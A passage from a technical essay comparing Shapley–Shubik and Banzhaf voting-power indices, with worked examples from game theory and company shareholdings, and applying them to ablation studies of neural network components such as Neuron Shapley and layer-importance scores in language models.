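where Σw² is the sum of all the squared weights. Leech sets out the reasoning. With fair coins, the total weight that is on follows a roughly normal curve, centred on half the full weight, with a variance of Σw²/4. Component i is critical when the others' total falls in a band of width wᵢ just below the quota. If the quota is half the full weight, this band lies at the top of the curve, so the probability is the width of the band times the height of the peak. A component with twice the weight has a band twice as wide and therefore twice the power.

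The formula suggests a limit theorem, in which the ratio of any two voters' powers should approach the ratio of their weights as more voters join and the quota stays at half the total weight. Penrose did not prove this, and it is not always true. Lindner and Machover's counterexample has one input of weight 1 and any number of inputs of weight 2. With 100 inputs of weight 2, the weight-1 input has exactly as much power as each of the others. With 101, it has none, because the others' combined weight is always either past the quota or more than 1 short of it.

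They prove the theorem for the Banzhaf index when the weights are whole numbers from a finite list and the weights that keep recurring have no common factor. For the Shapley–Shubik index, they prove it at any fixed quota between 0 and 1, as long as each voter's share of the total weight becomes negligible while voters of the same weight together keep a substantial share. They conjecture that the theorem almost always holds for both indices.

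Chang, Chua and Machover later tested the conjecture by simulation, in a paper also called *L S Penrose's limit theorem*. *Voting Power and Proportional Representation* reports that power was roughly proportional to weight for the Shapley–Shubik index at every quota not close to 1, and for the normalised Banzhaf index at a quota of one half. Real voting bodies with dispersed weights behave similarly. Under the Treaty of Nice rules for a European Union of 27 members, Lindner and Machover found that every country's normalised Banzhaf index was within 10 per cent of its share of the votes, and its Shapley–Shubik index within 5 per cent. Leech found that the largest shareholder in Aurora, a company with widely dispersed shares, held 2.93 per cent of the votes and had a normalised Banzhaf index of 3.04 per cent and a Shapley–Shubik index of 3.00 per cent.

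Abraham Neyman proved a much more general guarantee for the Shapley–Shubik index in 1982, which Kurz (2018) describes in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*. The sum of the gaps between each voter's index and its share of the weight can be made as small as desired if the largest share is small enough and the quota is farther from both 0 and 1 than some fixed multiple of the largest share. The quota condition is necessary because at a quota of 1 every voter has a veto and weights no longer matter. The theorem does not give a threshold for the largest share, but Kurz conjectures that this sum is at most five times the largest share, divided by the smaller of the quota and 1 minus the quota. With a largest share of 1 per cent and a quota of one half, that bound would be 0.1.

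Kurz also shows that no such theorem is possible for the Banzhaf index. His counterexamples include a case where a single large player faces many small ones and a case where no player stands out. In one version of the second, a unit has 23 inputs of weight 242 and 2,662 inputs of weight 1, with a quota of exactly half the total. No input has more than 3 per cent of the weight. The weak inputs together have almost a third of it, but their combined normalised Banzhaf share is less than 0.01 per cent.

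This happens because, under the coin flips, the total is typically about 121 short of the quota when 11 strong inputs are on and about 121 above it when 12 are on. The number of weak inputs that are on has a standard deviation of only 26, so chance variation almost never makes up a difference of 121. But the weak inputs matter a great deal as a group. The unit needs only six strong inputs to fire when all the weak inputs are on, and 17 when they are all off. A Banzhaf ranking would show 23 dominant components but not this group effect. In larger versions of the example, the Shapley–Shubik shares of both groups approach their weights, as Neyman's theorem requires.

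Leech tried to save the limit theorem by replacing the number of voters with an effective number, (Σw)²/Σw², which political scientists call the Laakso–Taagepera index. It equals n when all n voters have equal weight and falls when a few voters hold most of the weight. According to his restated theorem, power on both indices becomes proportional to weight as the effective number grows. This explains why power is close to proportional to weight in Aurora but not in companies with one dominant shareholder. However, the effective number also grows without limit in Lindner and Machover's counterexample and in Kurz's, so a large effective number is not enough to guarantee proportionality.

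The Banzhaf index also stops being proportional to the weights when the quota moves away from one half, although the effect can be small. Kurz considers a unit in which half the inputs have weight 2 and half have weight 1. At a quota of one half, the heavier inputs have twice the power of the lighter ones. In a large unit, the ratio is about 1.92 at a quota of two-thirds, and it falls to 1 as the quota approaches 0 or 1.

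*Voting Power and Proportional Representation* cites a result, published by Shapley in 1961, that holds without taking a limit. If the quota is random, with every level equally likely, each voter's expected Shapley–Shubik index equals its share of the weight. In any ordering, a voter with 5 per cent of the weight moves the running total through 5 per cent of the possible quotas, so it has a 5 per cent chance of bringing the total to the quota. In a neural network the effective quota changes from prompt to prompt, so Shapley scores averaged over many prompts may follow the weights more closely than scores from a single prompt.

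### Splitting and fusing components

An experimenter can treat an attention head as one player or each dimension of its output as a separate player. Game theorists have studied the same choice as a form of cheating, in which a voter splits its votes among several false identities to gain power.

Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, start with three players of weight 2, each with a third of the power on both indices. One of them splits into two players of weight 1, and the effect depends on the quota:

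- At quota 6, every player is still necessary, and there are now four. The two halves have a combined share of 1/2 on both indices.
- At quota 5, their combined share falls to 1/4 on the normalised Banzhaf index and 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index.
- At quota 4, it stays at 1/3 on both.

The indices can also move in opposite directions. In a game with one player of weight 2, four players of weight 1 and a quota of 5, splitting the heavy player into two players of weight 1 lowers their combined Shapley–Shubik share from 2/5 to 1/3 but raises their combined normalised Banzhaf share from 5/17 to 1/3.

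In a game that starts with n players, splitting a player in two can raise its combined Shapley–Shubik share by a factor of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2, and can lower it by a factor of up to (n + 1)/2. The normalised Banzhaf share can at most double. Aziz and his co-authors prove that it cannot fall by more than a factor of n, and in the worst case they found, it falls by a factor that grows only with the square root of n. By the 2-efficiency property, the raw Banzhaf values of the two halves always add up to the original value, so any change in the normalised share comes from changes in the other players' raw values.

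The property does not extend to larger groups, because each merger changes the values of the players still to be merged. For example, a layer might have 11 heads with 64 dimensions each, where every dimension has weight 1 and the layer produces its output when more than half of the 704 dimensions are on. The scores of one head then depend on what the experimenter counts as a player.

| Players | Raw Banzhaf value of the head | Normalised Banzhaf share | Shapley–Shubik share |
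|---|---|---|---|
| 704 separate dimensions | 1.92 (sum over its 64 dimensions) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 11 whole heads | 0.25 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| This head whole, the other 640 dimensions separate | 0.99 | 55% | 10.0% |

The weights and the quota are the same in all three rows, and the Shapley–Shubik share barely changes. A study that ablates some parts of a network as whole heads and others neuron by neuron resembles the last row, and its normalised Banzhaf scores could make an ordinary head look dominant.

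Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) prove in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* that this difference between the indices is general. They call players with a single vote small and all others big. The big players' combined Shapley–Shubik share is never more than twice their share of the votes, but their Banzhaf share can exceed their vote share by any factor. A single big player's Shapley–Shubik index is at most its number of votes divided by the number of players. The whole head in the last row, with 64 votes among 641 players, reaches this limit.

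Neither index has a comparable lower limit. If the layer needed all 704 dimensions, the whole head would be one of 641 equally necessary players, with a share of 0.16 per cent, while splitting it into its 64 dimensions would give it 9.1 per cent. If only one player is big, splitting it completely into single votes gives it exactly its share of the weight. Gafni and his co-authors show that this share is always at least half of the largest Shapley–Shubik share any split could give it. Counting the smallest units separately is therefore a fairly safe choice for Shapley scores, although it requires far more players.

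Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, considers voters who agree to cast all their votes for whichever side wins a majority within their bloc. A hidden unit that fires when at least two of its three inputs are on also applies majority rule to those inputs.

With nine separate voters and simple majority rule, each voter has a raw Banzhaf value of 0.273. If three of them form a bloc, a member's vote matters when the other two members disagree (probability 1/2) and the bloc's three votes decide the result (probability 50/64), so each member's value rises to 0.391. Each outsider's value falls to 0.156, and the average over all nine falls to 0.234. If the outsiders respond by forming two more blocs of three, each voter's value is 0.250, less than with no blocs.

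Gelman proves that no arrangement of blocs gives voters higher average voting power than simple majority rule without blocs. If only one bloc forms among n voters, its members gain most when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of n, or about 14 out of 101. Inputs of equal weight can therefore have unequal raw Banzhaf values just because some of them feed a shared hidden unit. When all nine inputs feed such units in groups of three, each input still has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/9, so that index does not reveal the hidden layer.

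### Correlated votes

The square-root law assumes that voters decide independently. Penrose used it to argue that each state's power in an assembly of states should be proportional to the square root of its population. Kirsch, in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, asks what happens to this rule if voters in the same state tend to agree.

In his "common belief" model, a random number Z between −1 and 1 represents the general mood about a proposal, and each voter independently votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. In ablation, this probability is the keep rate shared by all the components. Fixing Z at 0 gives the Banzhaf experiment, and drawing it uniformly gives the Shapley experiment. The expected margin of victory grows with the square root of the population when Z is always 0, but in direct proportion to the population when Z has any fixed spread. If the spread narrows as the population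 grows, the margin can grow at any rate between these two.

When the shared probability Z varies, the proportion of yes votes is spread over a range that does not narrow as voters are added, so the chance of any one exact count is roughly proportional to 1/n. If Z is uniform, the chance is exactly 1/n, which is the Shapley–Shubik index.

Election results are closer to this pattern. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) found that the probability of a decisive vote in US and European elections is approximately proportional to 1/n.

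The square root law can hold even when votes are correlated. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) also considers voters who influence one another directly, using a model that physicists developed for magnets. While the influence is weak, the expected margin still grows with the square root of the population N, but with a larger constant. At a critical strength of influence, the margin grows as N to the power 3/4, and above that strength it grows in proportion to N.

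In an ablation study, the experimenter decides how strongly the components' states are correlated. Suppose that for each run on the 101-input unit, the experimenter draws a keep rate uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 and keeps each input with that probability. An input's average effect at quota 51 falls from 0.080 to 0.047, because fewer runs are close to an even split. At quota 67 it rises from 0.0005 to about 0.006, because runs with a keep rate near 0.6 sometimes reach the quota.

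## One strong or indispensable component among many weak ones

When components are interchangeable, the Shapley–Shubik and normalised Banzhaf indices both divide the credit equally. They can differ widely when one component is much stronger than the rest or the output cannot occur without it. Game theorists worked out most of the mathematics for voting bodies such as company meetings, where a few large shareholders vote alongside thousands of small ones.

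### Oceanic games

An oceanic game has a few large voters, each with a fixed share of the total weight, and a mass of small voters, each with a vanishingly small share. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, called this mass an "ocean" to suggest that it has no order or cohesion. Shapiro and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games, I*, reached the same formula by splitting a block of votes into ever smaller pieces and tracking the scores of the voters outside the block.

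For one large voter with a share w of the weight, the Shapley–Shubik index follows from the random arrival times used earlier:

1. The large voter arrives at time t, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. By then a fraction t of the ocean has arrived, with a total weight of t(1 − w). There are so many small voters that chance variation around this figure is negligible.
3. The large voter reaches the quota q if the weight already present is below q by no more than w. This happens when t lies between (q − w)/(1 − w) and q/(1 − w).
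4. The length of that interval is w/(1 − w), and this is the index.

The quota cancels out as long as the whole interval lies between 0 and 1, which requires w ≤ q ≤ 1 − w. This roughly means that the large voter can neither pass nor block a proposal alone. Shapiro and Shapley called this the interior case.

In Leech's table of values for the formula w/(1 − w), a voter with 40 per cent of the weight has an index of 66.7 per cent, one with 10 per cent has 11.1 per cent, and one with 1 per cent has 1.01 per cent. In the interior case w is at most one half, so w/(1 − w) is at most 2w. This agrees with the factor-of-two limit that Gafni and colleagues proved for any finite number of players.

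For other quotas, *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) gives a version that keeps only the part of the interval between 0 and 1. For example, if the large voter has a veto but cannot win alone, its index is (1 − q)/(1 − w), which again depends on the quota.

### Cancelling votes under the Banzhaf index

Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, studied the same limit for the Banzhaf index. If every voter tosses a fair coin, almost exactly half of a large ocean of small voters votes yes, so an ocean of total weight α adds almost exactly α/2 to every coalition of large voters. We can therefore delete the small voters, lower the quota by α/2, and compute the large voters' Banzhaf values in the small game that remains.

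Leech compares the two limits for several pairs of large voters, with a quota of 51 per cent.

| Weights of the two large voters | Shapley–Shubik index | Quota after deleting the ocean | Normalised Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 41.7% and 8.3% | 21% | 100% and 0% |
| 20% and 20% | 22.2% and 22.2% | 21% | 50% and 50% |
| 20% and 5% | 24.9% and 4.9% | 13.5% | 100% and 0% |

In the first row, the voter with 30 per cent can reach the lowered quota alone, and the voter with 10 per cent can never change the outcome. With three large voters of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the lowered quota is 31 per cent. The largest voter needs one of the other two to reach it, as input A did in the earlier unit with weights 2, 1 and 1. The normalised indices are again 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

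Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, extends the cancelling argument to any keep rate t, so the ocean contributes tα instead of α/2. For a single large voter, the average effect is close to 1 when t lies in the interval found above and close to 0 elsewhere. The Shapley–Shubik index is the width of that interval, while the raw Banzhaf value depends only on whether the interval contains one half.

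### One component of weight 20 beside eighty of weight 1

Real networks have a finite number of components, so it helps to work through one finite case exactly. Suppose a unit has one strong input of weight 20 and eighty weak inputs of weight 1 each, for a total weight of 100, and the quota is 51.

**Shapley–Shubik index.** In a random ordering, the number of weak inputs ahead of the strong one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. The strong input reaches the quota if that number is from 31 to 50, which covers 20 of the 81 possibilities. Its index is therefore 20/81, or 0.247, close to the oceanic limit of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weak inputs split the other 61/81 equally, so each has 0.0094.

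**Raw Banzhaf value.** The strong input is critical when a fair coin leaves between 31 and 50 of the weak inputs on. The probability of 30 or fewer is 0.0165, and the probability of 51 or more is 0.0092:

β(strong) = 1 − 0.0165 − 0.0092 = 0.974.

A weak input is critical when the others have a total weight of exactly 50. Either the strong input is on with 30 of the other 79 weak inputs, or it is off and 50 of them are on:

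β(weak) = ½ × C(79, 30)/2⁷⁹ + ½ × C(79, 50)/2⁷⁹ = ½ × 0.0092 + ½ × 0.0055 = 0.0073.

The normalised Banzhaf index divides each input's raw value by the sum of all the raw values, which is 0.974 + 80 × 0.00734 = 1.561. The strong input's share is 0.974/1.561 = 0.624, and each weak input's share is 0.0047.

Removing the strong input from the intact unit changes nothing, because the eighty weak inputs have a combined weight of 80 and can fire the unit without it. Removing any one weak input also changes nothing, so all 81 single-component ablation scores are zero. The strong input alone falls 31 short of the quota. Its normalised Banzhaf share is still 62 per cent, which reflects how often it decides the result when about half of the weak inputs are missing.

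The Banzhaf share also depends on how finely the weak weight is divided. If we replace the eighty weak inputs with 800 inputs a tenth the size, keeping the proportions the same, the strong input's Shapley–Shubik index rises only from 0.247 to 0.250. But the weak inputs' combined normalised Banzhaf share falls from 38 per cent to less than one part in ten million, because their total almost never varies enough by chance to close the gap to the quota.

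Penrose's formula for unequal weights fails here because it relies on each input being critical only in a narrow band of totals. The strong input's band is 20 wide, while the weak inputs' total has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the band covers nearly that total's whole distribution. Lindner and Machover's refined approximation would give 1.78, which is impossible for a probability.

Adding more weak inputs does not solve this. Leech's effective number of voters is 20.8 for this unit. He shows that if one voter holds a fixed share k of the weight, this number cannot exceed 1/k², so a voter with 20 per cent of the weight limits it to 25, however many small voters join.

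### How the quota changes the comparison

The next table keeps the same 81 inputs and changes only the quota.

| Score of the strong input | Quota 51 | Quota 60 | Quota 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 0.974 | 0.544 | 0.000001 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.624 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Single-component ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At quota 60, the fair coin leaves about 40 weak inputs on, and the strong input brings the total to about 60. Whether the unit fires then often depends on one or two weak inputs, so each weak input's raw value rises from 0.007 to 0.044. At quota 81, the unit cannot fire without the strong input, even with every weak input on. Yet the strong input's normalised Banzhaf index is only 2.3 per cent, because the unit also needs 61 weak inputs and the fair coin very rarely leaves that many on.

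The strong input's Shapley–Shubik index is 20/81 at every quota from 20 to 81, and smaller outside that range. Its average over quotas from 1 to 100 is exactly 0.20, the strong input's share of the weight, as Shapley's 1961 result on random quotas implies.

Weber calls quotas like 60 "pitfalls". They occur where the weight of some set of large voters plus the ocean's average vote exactly equals the quota. In his example, three large voters have 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the weight, the ocean of small voters has the remaining 10 per cent, and the quota is 55 per cent. When the 30 and 20 per cent voters are on and the largest is off, they need exactly half the ocean to reach the quota. As the number of small voters grows, the ocean's share of the normalised Banzhaf index rises to essentially all of it, although the ocean has only a tenth of the weight.

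If the largest voter takes a tiny amount of weight from the ocean, the large voters' normalised indices jump to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If it gives a tiny amount away instead, they jump to 1/3 each. The large voters can therefore raise their indices by giving up weight. The effect is gradual in a finite game. The small voters' combined share is 42 per cent with 100 of them and 88 per cent with 10,000.

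Weber takes this as a reason to measure power in weighted voting only with the Shapley–Shubik index. His objection applies mainly to normalising the Banzhaf values. At a pitfall, a large voter's raw Banzhaf value does not collapse, because it is the average of its values just above and just below the critical quota. The large voters' normalised shares vanish because the sum of the small voters' raw values grows without limit. Reporting raw values avoids this problem, although they too can change sharply with the quota.

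### Large and small shareholders

Leech's British data include companies with one dominant shareholder and companies with many shareholders of similar size. His records list only the largest holdings in each company, so for the main calculation he assumes the unlisted holdings are as large as they could be without being listed. The next table gives both indices for the largest shareholder in each of six companies.

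| Company | Largest holding | Second holding | Normalised Banzhaf index of the largest | Shapley–Shubik index of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conder Group | 35.3% | 12.5% | 92.2% | 50.5% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 93.0% | 44.8% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 37.2% | 35.6% |
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 98.1% | 28.3% |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| Aurora | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

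In Conder Group, the second shareholder has 12.5 per cent of the votes but a normalised Banzhaf index of only 0.3 per cent, against 8.9 per cent on the Shapley–Shubik index. The cancelling argument explains the low Banzhaf figure. If about half of the other small holdings vote yes, they contribute 26 per cent. The leader's 35 per cent brings the total to 61 per cent, so the proposal passes without the second holder. If the leader votes no, the second holder can raise the total only to 39 per cent, and the proposal fails.

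The largest shareholders in Sun Life and Liberty have stakes of almost equal size, but Liberty has a second shareholder whose stake matches the largest. When those two disagree, their votes cancel, and the smaller shareholders decide. The largest shareholder's normalised Banzhaf index is 98 per cent in Sun Life and 20 per cent in Liberty, while its Shapley–Shubik index falls only from 28 to 25 per cent. Similarly, if a network had two equally strong components, each would appear much less dominant on the Banzhaf index than if it were the only strong one.

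In Aurora, where power follows weight closely, the oceanic formula estimates the Banzhaf index poorly. When Leech treats the 38 listed holders as large and everyone else as an ocean, the leader's normalised index is 7.4 per cent instead of 3.0 per cent, because the formula assigns no power to the ocean and the listed holders share all the power.

In another company, Berisford, the largest shareholder has 5.8 per cent of the votes. Its normalised Banzhaf index is 8 per cent if the unlisted holdings are as large as possible, but 53 per cent if they form an ocean. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 6.1 per cent in both cases.

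Leech prefers the Banzhaf index partly because the London Stock Exchange treats a holding of 30 per cent or more as controlling. He therefore expects such a holder's index to be close to 1 in nearly all cases. Securicor's largest shareholder has a Banzhaf index close to 1 but a Shapley–Shubik index far below 1. However, this test concerns influence over scattered shareholders who are free to vote either way, and a network in normal use does not lose half of its components at random. The company data are therefore weak evidence for preferring the Banzhaf index for networks.

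### An indispensable component

The Banzhaf index often gave the leading component a larger share than the Shapley–Shubik index did in the cases above. But it gives the leading component a smaller share in a unit that has one indispensable input and 100 weak ones and fires when the indispensable input and at least 51 weak ones are on.

In a random ordering, the number of weak inputs ahead of the indispensable one is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The indispensable input completes the requirement when that number is at least 51, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 50/101, or about 0.495. The 100 weak inputs share the remaining 51/101 equally, so each has an index of about 0.005.

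The raw Banzhaf value of the indispensable input is the probability that a fair coin leaves at least 51 weak inputs on. The probability of exactly 50 is 0.0796, and the rest divides equally above and below:

β(indispensable) = (1 − 0.0796)/2 = 0.460.

A weak input is critical when the indispensable one is on and exactly 50 of the other 99 weak inputs are on:

β(weak) = ½ × C(99, 50)/2⁹⁹ = ½ × 0.0796 = 0.0398.

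The raw values add up to 0.460 + 100 × 0.0398 = 4.44. The normalised Banzhaf index therefore gives the indispensable input 0.460/4.44 = 0.104, about a tenth of the credit, and each weak input 0.009.

The number of weak inputs required explains much of this result. The requirement of 51 is almost exactly the total expected from fair coin flips, so a single weak input is unusually likely to be critical. Other requirements lead to very different scores for the same indispensable input.

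| Weak inputs required, out of 100 | Shapley–Shubik index | Raw Banzhaf value | Normalised Banzhaf index | Single-component ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.703 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 51 | 0.495 | 0.460 | 0.104 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.307 | 0.00004 | 0.024 | 1 |

Which index is more concentrated depends on the requirement. The normalised Banzhaf index gives nearly all the credit to the strong input when the requirement is 30, but nearly all of it to the weak inputs when the requirement is 70. The strong input's Shapley–Shubik index varies much less, but it also falls as the unit needs more of the weak inputs, because a weak input is then the last one required in more of the orderings.

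The United Nations Security Council is a real voting body of this kind, except that it has five indispensable members instead of one. These are the permanent members, who each have a veto. There are ten other members, and a proposal needs nine votes to pass. Weber writes the rule as a weighted game in which the permanent members have weight 7, the others have weight 1, and the quota is 39. Each permanent member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 19.6 per cent and a normalised Banzhaf index of 16.7 per cent.

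### The combined share and the share of one weak component

Many tiny scores can add up to a large combined share. In the 20-plus-80 unit, the weak inputs together have 75 per cent of the Shapley–Shubik index, but the strong input scores 26 times as much as any one of them. On the normalised Banzhaf index, the weak inputs' combined share is 38 per cent, and the strong input scores 133 times as much as each of them. A bar chart of either index would show one tall bar and eighty very short ones, and a reader could easily miss that the short bars together represent most of the Shapley–Shubik credit.

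In the indispensable unit with a requirement of 51, the weak inputs together have 50.5 per cent of the Shapley–Shubik index and 89.6 per cent of the normalised Banzhaf index. The indispensable input still ranks first on both, so a ranking alone would not show that its score is 98 times that of a weak input on the Shapley–Shubik index and about 12 times on the Banzhaf index.

The two kinds of share can even move in opposite directions. Before 1965, the Security Council had six non-permanent members and required seven votes out of eleven. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* gives each of those members a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.22 per cent, or 1.3 per cent for all six. In the enlarged council, the ten non-permanent members have a combined index of 1.9 per cent, but only 0.19 per cent each. Their combined normalised Banzhaf share rose more, from 9.5 to 16.5 per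 cent, and the share of each seat rose slightly.

Adding the weak components' separate scores also doesn't give the score they would get if an experimenter always kept or ablated them together. That score has to be computed directly. In the 20-plus-80 unit, the eighty weak inputs can reach the quota of 51 without the strong input, so as a single player they would score 1 on both indices and the strong input would score 0. In the indispensable unit, the merged group and the indispensable input would each score 1/2.

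### Which networks would resemble each case

A transformer adds the outputs of its attention heads and other components to a running total at each word position. If many heads push that total towards the same answer, one of them strongly, the network resembles the 20-plus-80 unit. Removing the strong head does not change the answer, because the other heads still give it a higher score than any alternative. The resemblance is closest when later layers do not depend on the strong head for their inputs.

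An indispensable component would be one that every route to the output passes through. It might be a narrow layer with no connection around it, or an early component that supplies information that many later components need and cannot get elsewhere. Unlike a strong component in a sum, it has no substitute, even if all the weak components are working.

A component can also become indispensable without having a special position. In the 20-plus-80 unit, the strong input became indispensable when the quota rose above 80. The same head could therefore be replaceable on a prompt where the right answer leads by a wide margin and indispensable on one where the lead is small. Averaging scores over many prompts would combine the two cases.

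Measuring at several keep rates helps tell the two units apart. The table gives the leading input's share of the total biased Banzhaf value in the unit with a quota of 51 and in the indispensable unit that needs 51 weak inputs.

| Keep rate | Strong input's share, 20-plus-80 unit | Indispensable input's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 8.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | almost 100% |

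At a keep rate of 0.5, the strong but replaceable input looks dominant and the indispensable one does not. At 0.7 the order reverses, because the weak inputs usually reach the quota without the strong one, while the indispensable input still has no substitute. As the keep rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the strong input's unnormalised average effect falls from 0.974 to less than one in a billion, and the indispensable input's rises from 0.46 to almost 1.

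The 3.9 per cent in the last row is an exact figure that no experimenter could reproduce by sampling. At that keep rate, the raw values of all 81 inputs add up to about one in 700 million, so a normal number of random ablations would almost certainly show no change in the output.

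## Neuron Shapley and other Shapley scores for components

Each input to a unit with 81 inputs and a known quota can be scored exactly. A trained network has thousands of components and no formula for the value of a coalition, so an experimenter has to measure each value by running the network. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou introduced Neuron Shapley, which made it practical to compute Shapley values for neurons in large image networks. Researchers had previously done this only in fairly small models.

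Others have since scored experts, attention heads and whole layers in similar ways, and many report that a few components dominate. This could mean that those components hold most of the total score, that they are jointly necessary (removing them together makes the output fail), or that they are jointly sufficient (the output survives when only they are left). None of these claims implies the others, and few studies test them all.

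### How Neuron Shapley estimates its scores

The method works as follows:

1. Use mean ablation to switch filters off.
2. Start with the whole network, remove the filters one by one in a random order, and measure accuracy after each removal. Each drop in accuracy is the removed filter's marginal contribution to the filters still working.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and record a contribution of zero for every filter not yet removed.
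4. Repeat with new random orders and average each filter's contributions. Stop measuring a filter once its score is clearly inside or clearly outside the top k.

Without the early stop in step 3 and the selective measurement in step 4, the averages would be unbiased estimates of the Shapley values, but the computation would take far too long.

The early stop, or truncation, works because a badly damaged network is useless with or without one more filter. For Inception-v3, the larger of the two networks in the study, the threshold was an accuracy of 20 per cent. Removing about a tenth of the filters at random ruins this network, so the scores mainly reflect coalitions with at least nine-tenths of the filters still working.

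Step 4 borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler decides which slot machine to try next. The program keeps a running average and a confidence interval for each filter. It takes the k-th largest average as the boundary and measures only the filters whose intervals contain that boundary. The search ends when no such filters remain. With k set to 100, the program can separate the top 100 filters from the rest without measuring any of them precisely.

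Ghorbani and Zou compared this search with plain random sampling on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. Plain sampling needed about 100,000 measurements per filter, while the search needed fewer than 10,000 for most of them. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. Truncation reduced the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Even so, scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines.

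### The top filters of Inception-v3

Inception-v3 sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Ghorbani and Zou scored all 17,216 of its filters for their effect on overall accuracy, using 25,000 images, and kept another 25,000 for testing. Test accuracy was 74 per cent with every filter in place. It fell to 38 per cent when they removed the ten highest-scored filters, and to 8 per cent when they removed the top 20. Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance, but removing 20 random filters did not change it.

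This is strong evidence that the top filters are jointly necessary. The top 20 make up about 0.12% of the filters, and removing 20 at random does no harm. The top 100 tended to be in the early layers, whose outputs feed all later layers.

However, the other 17,000 filters also matter a great deal as a group. Removing a random tenth of the filters ruins the network, even though that tenth contains, on average, only two of the top 20. The study has no test that keeps only the top 20, but they are very unlikely to be sufficient, because the remaining nine-tenths of the network contains about 18 of them, along with more than 15,000 other filters, and still does not work.

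The paper calls the Shapley values "very sparse" but does not report what share of the total the top filters hold. The 36-point loss from removing ten filters does not measure that share, because a component can be necessary and still have a modest Shapley value. For example, the indispensable input that also needed 70 of 100 weak ones had only 31 per cent of the credit. The search is also a poor basis for estimating shares, because its error tolerance of 0.01 points is larger than the average filter's value, which is about 0.004 points if 17,216 filters divide about 74 points of accuracy.

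### Class-specific filters and repairs

The same procedure works with other value functions. To find filters that matter for one category, such as zebras, Ghorbani and Zou measured value as the proportion of that category's images that the network classified correctly. They first set aside the 20 per cent of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. In each of the four categories they present, removing the top 40 of the remaining filters sharply reduced recognition of that category and left overall accuracy intact. For carousels, recognition fell to 20 per cent without the top 10 filters and to 8 per cent without the top 20. Each test used only 25 images of the category, so 8 per cent is two images.

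These class-specific filters are therefore jointly necessary for their category but not sufficient, because recognising a carousel also depends on the general filters that the researchers had set aside. Removing filters in order of leave-one-out score did less damage than removing them in order of Shapley value.

In two further experiments, the researchers tried to repair a network by removing filters. In one, a SqueezeNet trained to tell men from women in celebrity photographs was much less accurate on black women. The researchers scored its filters on a second set of photographs, balanced by gender and race, and removed the filters with the most negative scores. Accuracy on black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, and average accuracy on the balanced set rose from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent.

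The other repair concerned adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it. Here the value of a coalition was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Removing the 16 highest-scored filters cut the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74 to 67 per cent. That attack depended on those 16 filters, but Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knew of the change could design a new attack. The attack scores and the accuracy scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3, so a filter's importance depends heavily on the chosen value function.

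The result also depends on how the network was trained. In an additional experiment, SqueezeNet was trained with dropout, which switches each filter off at random half of the time during training. The raw Banzhaf value averages over subsets drawn in the same way. Most scores moved closer to zero, and removing high-scored filters did less damage, although removing the top 30 still destroyed the network's performance. Removing almost half of the filters, starting with the lowest-scored, did little harm. The higher-scored half was therefore close to sufficient, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a few dozen filters are sufficient.

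Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, reuse the whole procedure to help ResNet-18, another image network, learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. After each task, they freeze the highest-scored filters and train only the rest on later tasks. One test used ten tasks of ten image categories each. With up to 3 per cent of the filters reserved for each task, average accuracy was 71.7 per cent, against 59.7 per cent for an earlier method that also reserves part of the network for each task. With a budget of 50 per cent, the figures were 79.8 and 64.0 per cent.

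Vahedifar and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing filters by Shapley value. To establish this, they would need to freeze the same number of filters, chosen by a different ranking, and leave everything else unchanged. The experiment shows that high-scored filters are worth protecting. It is weaker evidence about whether they are sufficient in a finished network, because the rest of the network kept training around them.

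### Shares of the total for whole layers

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, do report shares of the total score, though for whole layers. Each transformer block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which processes each word position separately and, in Mixtral, is made up of the experts. The researchers treated every layer of both kinds as a player and removed a layer by letting its input pass through unchanged. A coalition's value was its accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of reading, science and common sense.

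| Model | Layers scored | Share of the top three | Share of three layers if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 29.1% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 160 | 37.0% | 1.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 64 | 37.5% | 4.7% |

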